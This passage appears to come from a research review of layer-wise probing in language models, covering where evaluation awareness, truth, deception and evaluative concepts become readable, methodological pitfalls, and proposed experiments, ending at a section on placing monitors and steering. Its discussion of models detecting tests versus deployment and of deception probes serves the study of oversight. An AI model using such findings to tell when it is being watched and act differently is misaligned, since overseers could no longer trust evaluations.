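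Small changes in the later layers could also move the peak a long way. Suppose wording alone gives an AUROC of about 0.75 at the first layer in two models. If a late layer reaches 0.79 in one and 0.72 in the other, the peak moves from the end of the network to the beginning, although the late-layer scores differ by only 0.07. With 200 texts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.024. Wording can't give 0.75 in every model, because the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.690. Publishing the AUROC at every layer, along with that of a classifier that counts words, would show how much of the shift comes from wording and small late-layer changes.

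Gemma's shift depends on one model with an AUROC of 0.586. When Nguyen and colleagues used the same benchmark, a classifier based only on prompt length scored 0.584. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark and found no sign of it, but that check does not address differences in wording.

### Format, tokens and newer models

Benchmark questions tend to look different from ordinary requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format and context separately in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 24, a standard probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests. It also classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after Devbunova rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone had almost no effect.

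The error hardly changed with depth, from 94.3% at layer 8 to 94.6% at layer 31, so sensitivity to format isn't confined to early layers. Devbunova then trained probes on all four combinations of format and context, which reduced the error at layer 24 to 7.2%. These probes may have learned to recognise context, or they may have learned what is typical of each data source, because all the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and all the test prompts came from other datasets.

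Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. The probes read the last token of the prompt in six newer models. In five of them, including Qwen3-32B, Olmo3-32B and Gemma4-31B, the probes peaked in the middle or late layers. These three models are about as large as Manek's biggest, so size alone does not move the peak to the start of the network.

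The sixth, a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, had an AUROC of about 0.8 in its earliest layers and near chance in later ones. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, the middle layers also separated tests from deployment, so the apparent early peak depended on which token they read. Their test texts still differed in topic, style and length, so wording may have contributed to all six results.

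They also found that the models rarely mentioned being tested. A second model judged that at least 93.9% of their responses showed no sign of it, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. Steering towards "test" increased such remarks by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in Qwen3-8B, but only by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In the Olmo models, the distinction was already readable before instruction training, and the training made it clearer.

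Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on six datasets using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The four best probes were at layers 23 and 24 of 80, or about 30% depth. Manek's two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, peaked at 37.5% and 43% depth. The peak may therefore come slightly earlier in larger Llama models, although the models are different versions and the studies used different training data.

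### Other properties in the same models

Researchers have measured three properties in the Qwen2.5 family, which allows a direct comparison. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives the best layer for judging truth at seven model sizes, using probes trained on 100,000 labels. The last column shows the layers that Lu and colleagues chose for the judgment axis.

| Qwen2.5 size | Awareness of tests | Truth | Judgment axis |
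|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33% | 67% | |
| 1.5B | 96% | 64% | |
| 3B | 97% | 75% | 74% |
| 7B | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| 14B | 2% | 65% | 60% |
| 32B | 3% | 70% | 68% |
| 72B | | 80% | 66% |

Truth stays between 64% and 80% depth, and the judgment axis between 60% and 74%. Awareness of tests appears to peak near the start of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, but neither truth nor the judgment axis moves in that direction. Truth detection in the first layer was close to chance at every model size. The shift in Manek's experiment is therefore not part of a general shift of judgments towards early layers.

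The choice of layer also mattered less for truth probes as the models grew. Using the best layer instead of the last reduced the probe's error by 0.084 in the smallest model but only 0.018 in the largest. Late layers of large models therefore keep most of the information a probe can read, even though they are not the best layers to probe.

If anything, signs of error peak later in larger models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) looked for signs that a model's answer would be wrong in three sizes of Qwen3. These signs were clearest at a median depth of 68% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 69% at 8 billion, and 83% or 89% at 32 billion, depending on the token. That put the best layer 7 to 11 layers from the end of the network at every size. But the question set mattered about as much as model size, since at one token the median depth ranged from 58% for general trivia to 83%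 for medical questions.

Correctness shows the opposite pattern, peaking later in GPT-2 than in the larger, newer models in that comparison, but size is unlikely to be the reason. Qwen2.5-0.5B is smaller than GPT-2 Large, yet its truth peak is at 67% depth rather than at the last layer. Some judgments also peak earlier within GPT-2. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, Henry found the strongest separation for certainty and moral valence at layer 23 of 48, although credibility peaked at layer 45. Differences in training seem more likely to explain the late correctness peaks, though no experiment has isolated their effect.

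Ghosh and colleagues found no clear effect of model size on the onset of confidence representations in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so their results add little to the case for a shift with size.

### Why deeper models have higher best layers

Plotting the best layer's number against the number of layers can make a relationship with size look stronger than it is. A model with 80 layers can have its peak at layer 64, while a model with 24 layers cannot. If the relative depth r is unrelated to the number of layers L, the best layer is r · L, and its correlation with L is approximately

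1 / √(1 + v_r² · (1 + 1/v_L²))

Here v_r and v_L are the standard deviations of r and L, each divided by its mean. For the seven Qwen2.5 models, v_L is 0.45. If their peaks fell at random between 60% and 90% depth, the correlation between best layer and layer count would be about 0.96. A study could therefore report a correlation of 0.967 without finding that relative depth changes as models grow.

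The truth peaks in Qwen2.5 show the same effect. Their layer numbers correlate at 0.99 with the total number of layers in the model. Their relative depth correlates at 0.67 with the number of layers, and this falls to 0.22 without the 72-billion-parameter model. Relative depth is the relevant measure for a shift with scale, and its correlation here depends mainly on that one model.

Deeper models also give researchers more layers to choose from, which can inflate the best score. To avoid this, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested the same number of evenly spaced layers in every model and chose the best one on separate data. Taking the highest-scoring layer instead would have raised accuracy by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and this inflation did not consistently grow with model depth.

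A broad peak is still hard to locate after this correction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three eighths of the depth upward, so a difference of a few layers between the peaks of two such models would mean little.

### Sizes without a depth profile

Manek's comparison stops at 32 billion parameters and includes no Qwen2.5 model between 7 and 14 billion, where the peak appears to jump from the middle of the network to the first layer. Qwen2.5-72B would be the obvious next model to test, since its truth and judgment peaks are already known.

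Layer-by-layer evidence becomes scarce as models get larger. The largest models with such results have 27 billion parameters for deception (Kumar), 70 billion for awareness of tests (Nguyen and colleagues), and 72 billion for truth and judgment. Hollinsworth and colleagues probed a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, but they combined six layers. Their data could provide a rough depth profile if they also scored each layer separately, ideally on the hidden-goal denials, where the text contains few clues for the probe.

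## Many concepts compared in the same models

The peaks reported for truth, harm, confidence and awareness of tests come mostly from different research groups, so some of the gaps between these peaks may reflect differences in method. Applying one method to many properties in the same models would give a fairer comparison. Henry's *The Concept Allocation Zone* (May 2026, heavily corrected that August) attempted this with seven concepts in 35 models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In the corrected analysis, whether the concepts peak in a consistent order depends on the rule used to choose each concept's main peak.

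For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of texts, one expressing the concept and one not. Henry then ran the texts through the models under study and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. The concepts are properties of the text, so "certainty", for example, means how strongly a claim is worded, which may have little to do with how confident the model is.

### The separation score

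At each layer ℓ, Henry calculates how far apart the two groups of texts are, relative to the spread within them:

S(ℓ) = ‖a − b‖ / √(½(V_a + V_b))

Here a and b are the average vectors of the two groups, and V_a and V_b are the groups' variances, summed over all the numbers in the vector.

Suppose a vector has only two numbers. Two texts about reliable sources give (7, 9) and (1, 1), and two about unreliable sources give (5, −2) and (−3, 4). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), which are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. The variances of the two numbers add up to 9 + 16 = 25 in the first group and 16 + 9 = 25 in the second, so S = 5/√25 = 1. If the next layer doubled every number, the distance between the averages and the spread within each group would both double, and S would still be 1. So the score doesn't rise just because vectors get longer with depth.

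However, the layer with the highest S may not be the one where a probe works best. If two normally distributed groups have averages 5 apart and a variance of 25, all along the line between those averages, S is 1 and a probe reading that line has an AUROC of 0.76. If the variance along the line is instead 1 and there is a variance of 49 in an unrelated direction, S falls to 5/√50, or 0.71, but the probe's AUROC rises above 0.99. Henry acknowledges this weakness. It matters because a few directions account for much of the variance in real residual streams.

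Trained probes can also score close to the maximum on texts of this kind. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a companion paper on how concept directions change between layers, used a second set of pairs, written by 14 language models. It reports an average AUROC of 0.998 for trained probes across 17 concepts in six models. A peak in S therefore marks where the two groups are furthest apart relative to their spread, but a probe may separate them almost perfectly many layers earlier.

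### Seven concepts in GPT-2 XL

The worked example is GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers numbered from zero.

| Concept | What differs between the texts | Main peak | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | whether something is negated | layer 13 | 27% |
| Time order | the sequence of events | layer 21 | 44% |
| Certainty | how strongly the text asserts something | layer 23 | 48% |
| Moral valence | morally good or bad | layer 23 | 48% |
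| Sentiment | positive or negative tone | layer 24 | 50% |
| Causation | whether one event causes another | layer 25 | 52% |
| Credibility | how trustworthy a source is | layer 45 | 94% |

Five of the seven concepts peak within five layers of each other. The exceptions are negation, which peaks earliest, and credibility, which peaks latest. The four evaluative concepts (certainty, moral valence, sentiment and credibility) peak on average at layer 28.8, compared with 19.7 for the other three, but nearly all of that gap comes from the two exceptions. Without them, the averages are 23.3 and 23.

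The earliest and latest peaks are also uncertain. Negation has a second peak at layer 19 that scores almost as high as the one at layer 13. Credibility peaked at layer 29 in the May version, then moved to layer 45 when Henry rebuilt the data with the full 250 pairs. Its late peak isn't typical of other models either, since a separate analysis placed credibility in the first quarter of the network in 9 of 28 models.

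The depth at which a concept peaks also depends on the texts used. Henry repeated the measurement in four models with pairs written by the 14 language models instead of by Claude alone. Broad categories of concept kept their order, but the median concept's peak moved by about 9.4 percentage points of depth. The five clustered concepts in GPT-2 XL span only eight points, so their order could easily change with different texts.

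### Several peaks, several directions

Henry divides the network at the low points of S, so that each stretch of layers contains one peak, and calls each stretch a concept allocation zone. Together the zones cover every layer, so a concept with a single peak, such as causation in GPT-2 XL, has one zone that spans the whole network. A zone therefore describes the curve and shouldn't be mistaken for a part of the model that handles the concept.

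Concepts have an average of 2.2 zones per model. In GPT-2 XL, credibility has a peak at layer 45 and a smaller one at layer 9. When a concept has an early and a late peak, the directions that separate the texts at those peaks are quite different. Across 34 such cases, the average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41. Unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.02, so the early and late directions overlap, but a probe trained at one peak would be a poor fit at the other.

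The direction also changes within a single zone. Across 29 base models and 17 concepts, Henry found an average similarity of 0.285 between the directions at the start and end of a zone. To check that this wasn't noise, he split the pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had a similarity of about 0.97 in seven models. That check used the peak layer, where estimates are most precise, so it probably overstates how reliable the directions at the start of a zone are, but noise there is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

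Henry predicted that early peaks reflect individual words and late ones reflect meaning, and tested this by comparing the directions with the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The similarity was about 0.02 at both peaks, no better than chance. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, although the first few layers could transform information about words enough to hide the match. It is also unclear whether the two peaks are separate representations or one that gradually rotates.

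### Is there a fixed order?

If concepts form in a set sequence, different models should put their peaks in roughly the same order. Henry built a consensus order from the average depth of each concept in 29 base models, then compared each model with it using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means as many pairs are in the same order as in the opposite order. Seven concepts form 21 pairs. If a model's order matches the consensus on 15 pairs and differs on 6, τ is (15 − 6)/21, or 0.43.

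The median across models was 0.05, which corresponds to 11 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order. Individual models ranged from −0.71 to 0.62, and 12 of the 29 were below zero. Random orders would give about the same result (p = 0.54).

The result changes if the main peak of each concept is simply the tallest. The median is then 0.43, from the same models and texts. The figure of 0.05 comes from choosing the peak whose zone has the highest score:

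score = (prominence / average S) · (1 + C at peak / average C) · √(zone width / number of layers)

Prominence is how far the peak rises above the higher of the low points on either side, and C is the share of the variance along the first principal component.

The two rules can give different depths for the same concept. In an invented 32-layer model with two zones of equal width, S peaks at 0.9 at layer 8 and at 1.0 at layer 28. The peak at layer 8 has a prominence of 0.3, because it is 0.3 above the higher of the low points on either side. The peak at layer 28 has a prominence of only 0.1, because S falls only to 0.9 by the last layer. If C is the same at both peaks, the one at layer 8 scores three times as high. Choosing the tallest peak therefore gives a depth of 88%, while choosing the highest-scoring peak gives 25%.

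Henry treats the score as the main rule because it matches his final definition of a zone, so his primary result is the less favourable one. Neither rule is clearly right, since a tall late peak and a prominent early one are both real features of the curve. However, the data rule out an order so strong that it appears however one picks the peak.

### Seventeen concepts

In a larger companion study, Henry measured 17 concepts in 28 base models and found a moderate tendency towards a shared order. The median τ was 0.404, which means that about 70% of the concept pairs in a typical model were in the consensus order. τ was positive in 27 models and zero in the other. Average depths ranged from 21% for specificity (how detailed a text is) to 81% for exfiltration (unauthorised transfer of data).

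This study used the tallest-peak rule, so its result should be compared with 0.43, not 0.05. The two results agree well, but they come from largely the same models and the same researcher. Ordering the 17 concepts under the score rule would be a more demanding test.

Henry also ranked the 17 concepts a third way, by the first layer after the main zone ends, averaged over 23 models, and got another order. Specificity still came first, at 63% depth, but exfiltration moved from last place to 12th, and threat severity came last, at 91%. Certainty, which was in the middle of the other ranking, was second-deepest. These depths are all high partly because the last zone always ends at the final layer.

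None of the 17 concepts is a recalled fact, so the project can't compare facts with judgments directly, only evaluations with other properties of a text. In the third ranking, the average depth is 80% for the five clearly evaluative concepts (sentiment, moral valence, credibility, certainty and threat severity) and 79% for the other twelve. So evaluations as a group are no deeper by this measure, although individual evaluations differ by almost 20 points.

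Evaluations might instead spread over more layers. In an early test of six concepts, those involving feeling or certainty had wider zones than those involving grammar or relations between events. Across 17 concepts and 45 models, the correlation between a concept's abstractness and the width of its zone was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in rank. Henry ranked the concepts by abstractness himself, so someone else's ranking might produce a different correlation.

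Some of the labels are also unreliable. When 31 people checked a sample of the pairs, none of the ten moral valence pairs passed, because the contrasting texts were morally bad rather than neutral. Henry notes that the measured depth is still valid for the contrast between good and bad, but not for whether a text has moral content. Causation and deception had a milder form of the same problem. In the original data, about 72% of the exfiltration pairs had swapped labels, which would shrink the distance between the two averages to 44% of its true value. Henry corrected these labels before the August versions.

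### What Henry withdrew

The May version reported a consistent order across models as one of its main results. The August version retracts that and several other claims.

| Finding | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the consensus order, seven concepts | median τ 0.473, positive in all 26 models | median τ 0.05, positive in 17 of 29 |
| Zones per concept and model | 3.4 | 2.2 |
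| Causation in GPT-2 XL | peaks near layer 13 and at layer 25 | one peak, at layer 25 |
| Change between early and late peaks | an abrupt "phase transition" | unresolved |
| Early peaks match early peaks in other models, and late match late | supported | left to later work |

Henry could not reproduce the original 0.473 and says the published description isn't detailed enough to recover how he obtained it. He also withdrew a claim about how instruction training moves concepts between layers. The August version confirms none of the seven predictions he published before running the full analysis.

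These open corrections make the remaining numbers easier to trust, but all the numbers come from one person. Henry describes himself as a security consultant and independent researcher in *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, a summary of the May version. He made the predictions, designed the peak detector partly on the data used to test those predictions, and judged the results. The data and code are public, so other researchers could repeat the analysis. The project's tests of where to extract or remove a concept's direction also give little support to the idea that the peak is a special layer.

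The choice of models also limits the results. Of the 29 base models, 21 have about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and 17 belong to the older GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. In the Gemma-2 family, 250 pairs were too few to estimate directions reliably. Only six of the 35 models had instruction training, while most models in studies of truth, harm and deception have had it.

### Comparisons by other researchers

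Work with different methods gives some support to a partial order. *Where meaning lives* (2026) measured properties of words, such as how common they are and how pleasant their meaning is. Instead of picking a peak, its authors averaged over the whole profile:

centre of mass = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ) / Σ s(ℓ)

Here s(ℓ) is the probe's selectivity at layer ℓ, normally its margin over a probe trained on random labels. A small change at one layer can shift the peak to a distant layer but barely changes this average. Word frequency came in early layers and emotional and social properties in later ones, with a similar order across models. Applying the same average to S would avoid having to choose between Henry's two rules.

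Judgments can form at different depths. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that truthfulness was strongest in the middle layers, while toxicity and sentiment formed in later ones.

For many concepts, a detector may work about equally well at any layer. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested about 175 concepts, such as "country" and "physics", at every layer of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average detection score was between 0.85 and 0.92 at every layer, and within any one model it varied by at most 0.056. This contrasts with the warning in Henry's May summary that probing the wrong layer yields noise. However, the concepts are mostly topics that single words can reveal, so the result may not extend to credibility or moral valence.

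## Why the depths differ

Many of the experiments described so far used Llama-3.1-8B, so we can compare their results within one model. The table also includes two new results. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave the model calendar sums such as "Four months from March is" and steered it towards a different month. The forum post *The Kinematics of Factual Commitment in Llama 3.1 8B* describes a probe that predicts whether the model is about to answer a question correctly.

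| Property | Layer (of 32) | Measure | Token | Prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements | 4 | probe nearly perfect | full stop | statement | Poulis and colleagues |
| Subject needs no more processing | 4.6 on average | frozen vector still gives the right answer | subject | "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" | Hochman and colleagues |
| Deception | 12 | best probe | statement's tokens | statement after an honest or deceptive instruction | Bajwa and Poesio |
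| Harm and refusal directions most alike | about 12 | cosine similarity | end of request, end of prompt | harmful or harmless request | Chua and colleagues |
| Truth, including negated statements | 12–16 | general direction overtakes polarity direction | full stop | statement | Poulis and colleagues |
| Judgment axis | 13 | agreement between reply formats | last of prompt | request for a verdict | Lu and colleagues |
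| Correctness of the model's own answer | 15 | probe, AUROC 0.95 | first of answer | question | *The Kinematics of Factual Commitment* |
| Correctness of a prepared answer | 16 | best probe | last of answer | question and answer | Cho and colleagues |
| User's wrong option leads | 19 onwards | logit lens | last of prompt | question and user's opinion | *When Truth Is Overridden* |
| Predicted month responds to steering | about 21 onwards | steering | last of prompt | calendar sum | Haim and McNamee |
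| Answer among the top ten words | 23 on average, if before the last layer | logit lens | last of prompt | TruthfulQA question | Gao |
| Truth of single sums | late | probe, only about 0.65 at layer 12 | full stop | sum | Poulis and colleagues |

These rows can support almost any order by depth. For example, the best layer for judging a prepared answer comes after recall by Hochman and colleagues' measure but before recall by Gao's.

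The rows also mix onsets, peaks and averages, measured at different tokens. Gao tested the base version of the model, while Poulis and colleagues and Cho and colleagues tested the instruction-trained version.

Five explanations could account for the spread, and more than one may be right:

- Judgments may need recalled content. If so, a judgment should become readable only after the fact it depends on, and changing that fact inside the model should change the judgment.
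- Tasks with more steps may finish later. In that case, a fact that takes three steps should appear about as late as a judgment that takes three.
- Late layers may turn abstract content into words. Probes should then find the content well before the logit lens does.
- Early peaks may come from the wording of the text. A text-only baseline should then match the probe, and the early peak should disappear when both classes use the same words.
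- The depths may depend on researchers' choices of labels, tokens and peaks. They should then move when those choices change, even if the model and the property stay the same.

### Wording and early peaks

Truth at layer 4 looks like an obvious candidate for an effect of wording, but simple word counting can't produce it in a balanced set of statements. A linear text-only classifier gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. For any weights,

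score(Paris, France) + score(Sydney, Australia) = score(Paris, Australia) + score(Sydney, France)

The two true statements are on the left and the two false ones on the right, so the true ones can't score higher on average. A probe that separates true statements from false ones must therefore use the combination of city and country. Bao and colleagues' test with random weights suggests that the model learned this combination, though perhaps only as a familiar pair of words.

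Wording better explains two other early results. Ghosh and colleagues measured early confidence onsets for recall, but at most of them a text-only baseline matched or beat the probe. Manek's first-layer probes for test awareness could have detected little besides wording.

The topic of a text also becomes readable early. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues clustered the activations of Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, on exam questions from 57 subjects. When the prompt included five worked examples, 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 consisted mostly of questions from a single subject. Without examples, the clusters matched the subjects much less closely.

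Any label that correlates with topic can therefore look readable in early layers. A companion post to *The Kinematics of Factual Commitment in Llama 3.1 8B* describes a probe meant to detect false answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.663 on a mixture of datasets, but it had learned which dataset each question came from. Within a single domain, it did worse than chance.

### Recall before judgment

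Simple truth fits the idea that judgments need recalled content, even though it becomes readable at layer 4, slightly before the average subject stops needing more processing. The probe at that layer detects only whether the city and country match, and the general truth direction becomes dominant later.

These figures can't establish the order, because they compare different facts, and each fact could still have a consistent order of its own. Hochman and colleagues also found that the layers a model needs for retrieval are often not adjacent. Since a second set of layers can usually replace them, there may be no single layer after which recall is complete.

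Arithmetic is harder to explain this way. Checking "37 + 15 = 52" requires no knowledge of cities or countries, yet its truth becomes readable in later layers than the truth of a statement about two cities. The judgment axis also applies to statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", where the model has no obvious fact to recall first. Having to recall facts may delay some judgments, but it doesn't explain most of the variation in depth.

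A direct test would be to change the recalled fact, as Zahedi and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. A similar swap could replace the France component at "Paris" with an Australia component while the model reads "Paris is in Australia". If a truth probe then rated the statement as true, the judgment would depend on the recalled country.

### Concept depth and the number of steps

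Before most of these experiments, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Exploring Concept Depth* that models represent simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They trained probes at every layer of nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using three datasets of factual claims, four on emotion or tone, and two on reasoning.

Probe accuracy changed across the layers differently for each of the three factual datasets. For statements about cities, it rose sharply to nearly 100%. For CommonClaim, it levelled off in the early layers. For Counterfact, which includes claims such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French", the probes needed deeper layers and remained less accurate. All three datasets involve judging facts, so a divide between facts and judgments can't explain the difference.

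Difficulty only partly explains why the depths differ. As a separate measure of difficulty, Jin and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to answer each dataset's questions directly. Some results fit their classification: the model scored 53% on Counterfact, which they class as complex, and 77% on the city statements, which they class as easy. But it also scored 70% on StrategyQA, which they class as complex, and only 56% on CommonClaim, which they class as easy. Their classification is also partly circular, because it relies on how early the probes succeeded.

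For the two reasoning datasets, accuracy tended to peak in the middle layers and then fall, so accuracy on a complex task does not always peak near the output. Adding random text to the input or reducing the precision of the model's weights also shifted concepts to deeper layers, although neither adds a reasoning step.

Jin and colleagues summarise each curve with two points:

jumping point = first layer where accuracy / previous layer's accuracy ≥ 1.1

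converging point = last layer where |accuracy / previous layer's accuracy − 1| < 0.03

These definitions can be misleading. A probe whose accuracy rises from 50% to 90% in steps of four percentage points has no jumping point. If accuracy instead levels off at layer 5 and stays flat, the converging point is the last layer.

Poulis and colleagues defined difficulty more precisely, as the number of operations needed to check a statement. As expected, counting over five cities became readable later than a single fact. But a statement that combined two facts was readable early, while a sum with one operation was readable late. The model might need several hidden steps for a sum and only one for a familiar fact, but this explanation is circular if depth is the only evidence for those steps. The number of operations also varies with sentence length in these tasks, which Poulis and colleagues acknowledge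 as a limitation.

Other results show the opposite pattern. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, confidence onset came earlier for harder maths problems than for easier ones. Gao reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, answers to questions about logical falsehoods entered the top ten words at layer 22.1 of 28 on average, while answers about history, psychology and weather all had the maximum value of 28. Gao concludes that knowledge a model can compute becomes explicit earlier than knowledge it has memorised.

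That comparison has the same weaknesses as Gao's main result. It uses only the first token of each answer and includes answers the model never predicts. In a second test, on exam questions, the answer stayed out of the top ten until the last layer for 99.1% of science and maths questions and 98.0% of humanities questions. This gives no sign that computable answers appear earlier.

A fixed threshold can also make a hard task look late because its probe peaks at a lower AUROC. Suppose the AUROCs of two probes rise in a straight line from 0.5 at the input to their highest values at layer 24, which are 1.0 for an easy task and 0.8 for a hard one. The easy task reaches 0.75 at layer 12 and the hard task at layer 20, although both probes have made half of their total gain by layer 12. This "half-rise" layer would be a fairer basis for comparing tasks such as F0, where the probe is nearly perfect,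 and F4, where it reaches only 0.82.

### Turning content into words

A simpler explanation for the late appearance of answer words is the method used to detect them. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) compared a classifier with the logit lens in Mamba-2, a language model that isn't a transformer. At layer 3, the classifier identified the category of a prompt, such as capitals or chemical elements, with 94% accuracy, while the logit lens produced fragments such as "dust" and "undle". The logit lens produced related words such as "located" and "symbol" only around layers 27 to 33. The categories may be easy to identify from the prompt's words, but the example still shows that the choice of method alone can produce a gap of more than 20 layers.

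Gao tried to show that only factual answers emerge late in the layers by running the logit lens on sentiment classification as well. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer stayed out of the top ten until the last layer in 0.5% of sentiment cases and 84.9% of factual ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened in 49.5% of sentiment cases and 70.4% of factual ones.

A sentiment question has only two likely replies, and both can enter the top ten before the model has computed which one applies. The right label's early appearance there may therefore not show that judgments come before facts, even though the model and the lens are the same. Requiring the right label to rank above the wrong one would better test when the model computes the judgment.

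Haim and McNamee give causal evidence that earlier and later layers do different things. They tested three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 144 calendar prompts. To change the input, they subtracted one starting month's average vector from another's and added the difference at the month's token. To change the output, they did the same at the last token, averaging over prompts that led to each predicted month. Changes to the input had most of their effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changes to the output in the last third.

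They also examined how the vectors are arranged, using passages from Wikipedia. In the early layers, the angle between two different tokens' vectors was unrelated to how much the model's predictions at those tokens differed. In the last third, larger angles went with larger differences in prediction. The final step of the model helps to explain why angles matter there. Leaving out the normalisation step, the scores for the next word are

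W · h = ‖h‖ · (W · v)

where W is the output matrix, h is the vector, and v is its direction, with length one. Changing the length scales every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so only the direction can affect which word comes first.

Haim and McNamee then changed direction and length separately. Changing only the direction at the last token worked in the late layers. Changing only the direction at the input tokens failed in every layer, and so did changing only the length at any token. They conclude that the early layers contain readable structure that doesn't control the prediction. Their results support this only for changes to direction or length alone, because the ordinary input changes, which altered both, did work in those layers.

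The reorganisation in Llama-3-8B seems to start earlier, although Doimo and colleagues measured something different. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways neighbouring vectors vary. This dimension rose from 2.5 near the input to about 14 around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The number of clusters also dropped, and clusters based on the answer letter (A to D) appeared only in the second half of the network, most clearly after fine-tuning.

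A shift from processing the context to preparing a prediction would explain why the reply formats in Lu and colleagues' experiment diverged in the later layers, and why answer words appear last. It doesn't explain why the truth of sums appears in late layers, because Poulis and colleagues gave the model no question to answer and measured truth with a probe, which can detect information that doesn't resemble a word.

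### Labels, datasets and the choice of peak

The best layer for detecting the same property can shift by most of the network's depth when the dataset changes. *TriLens* (2026) tests how well the uncertainty of the logit lens's prediction at each layer detects wrong answers. With this measure alone, the best layer in Llama-3-8B was 10 on HaluEval, 11 on SQuAD2, and 31, the last layer, on both HotpotQA and TriviaQA. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer ranged from 4 to 27.

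A single experiment can also support both an early and a late depth. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), probes for correctness did better than chance from the early layers in two models, but worked best on a broad plateau at about 60% to 65% depth.

The rule for choosing a layer also matters, as Henry showed by ordering the same concepts in two ways. In the companion paper, Henry found that even the direction of an apparent trend with model size depended on the rule used.

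Some differences between models remain even when the method is the same. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) measured how well the main direction of variation among emotions matched people's ratings of how pleasant those emotions are. In Apertus-8B, there was almost no match in the first half of the layers, but the correlation exceeded 0.60 at 63% depth. A Gemma model reached a similarly high peak with the opposite depth profile. If the number of steps or the need for recall determined the relative depth, the two profiles should have looked more alike.

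Differences in method can't explain the gap between cities and sums in Llama-3.1-8B either, because Poulis and colleagues used the same model, token, probe and score for both. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap at layer 12 is more than ten times the standard error of the score for sums, which is about 0.03 with 300 test sums.

### Crossing facts and judgments with steps

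An experiment could separate these explanations by reading facts and judgments of different lengths from the same texts. Each text would contain two claims, for example:

"Lyon and Nice are in the same country, and Madrid and Tokyo use the same currency."

For each claim independently, the researcher changes "same" to "different" in half the texts. The cities in the currency claim are never in the same country, so the model has to look up the currencies. The order of the claims also varies, so neither is always closer to the final full stop, where the researcher records the activations. Four probes then each read a different property from the same activations at each layer.

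| Property | Country claim | Currency claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: do the cities match? | 2 steps: find the countries, compare them | 3 steps: find the countries, find the currencies, compare them |
| Judgment: is the claim true? | 3 steps: as above, then check "same" or "different" | 4 steps: as above, then check "same" or "different" |

Matching and non-matching cities would appear equally often with "same" and "different", so a probe that detects only a match would predict truth at chance. If the cities are balanced too, a linear text-only classifier would be at chance on all four properties. The two claims give 16 combinations of matching and wording. With 100 texts per combination, the dataset would be about as large as the one Poulis and colleagues used for simple statements. The test set should contain only cities that weren't used to train the probes.

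Using the half-rise layers, the effects would be

extra lookup = ½[(currency fact − country fact) + (currency judgment − country judgment)]

judging = ½[(country judgment − country fact) + (currency judgment − currency fact)]

If the number of steps determines depth, the currency fact and the country judgment should appear at about the same layer. The half-rise layer might be 8 for the country fact, 12 for both the currency fact and the country judgment, and 16 for the currency judgment. If judgments have a depth of their own, it might be 8 for both facts and 16 for both judgments, because judging adds eight layers and an extra lookup adds none. A difference that comes only from the choice of peak should change when the researcher uses the onset or the best layer instead.

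Two more experiments would test the remaining explanations. If judgments depend on recall, replacing the country the model recalls for Lyon should change both the country it names and its verdict on statements about which country Lyon is in. If the late layers turn content into words, asking for the verdict in different words, such as "True" or "A", should affect mainly those layers.

The results could still be ambiguous. If the half-rise layers were 8, 12, 16 and 20, judging would add twice as many layers as a lookup, but that might be because checking the word "same" or "different" is slow. A control could use sentences such as "The lamp is red if Lyon and Nice are in the same country and blue otherwise", with the colours reversed in half of them. Working out the lamp's colour requires a similar check but no judgment of a claim. If the colour became readable as late as truth did, the check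 alone would be enough to explain the delay.

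## Where to attach monitors and steering

A developer needs to choose layers for monitoring and steering separately, but doesn't need to know why the depths differ. A monitor only has to read the information in time to act on it, while steering works only if later layers use the information it changes. The best layers for the two can be far apart, as they were for high-stakes conversations in Llama-3.1-8B.

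### One layer, an average or learned weights

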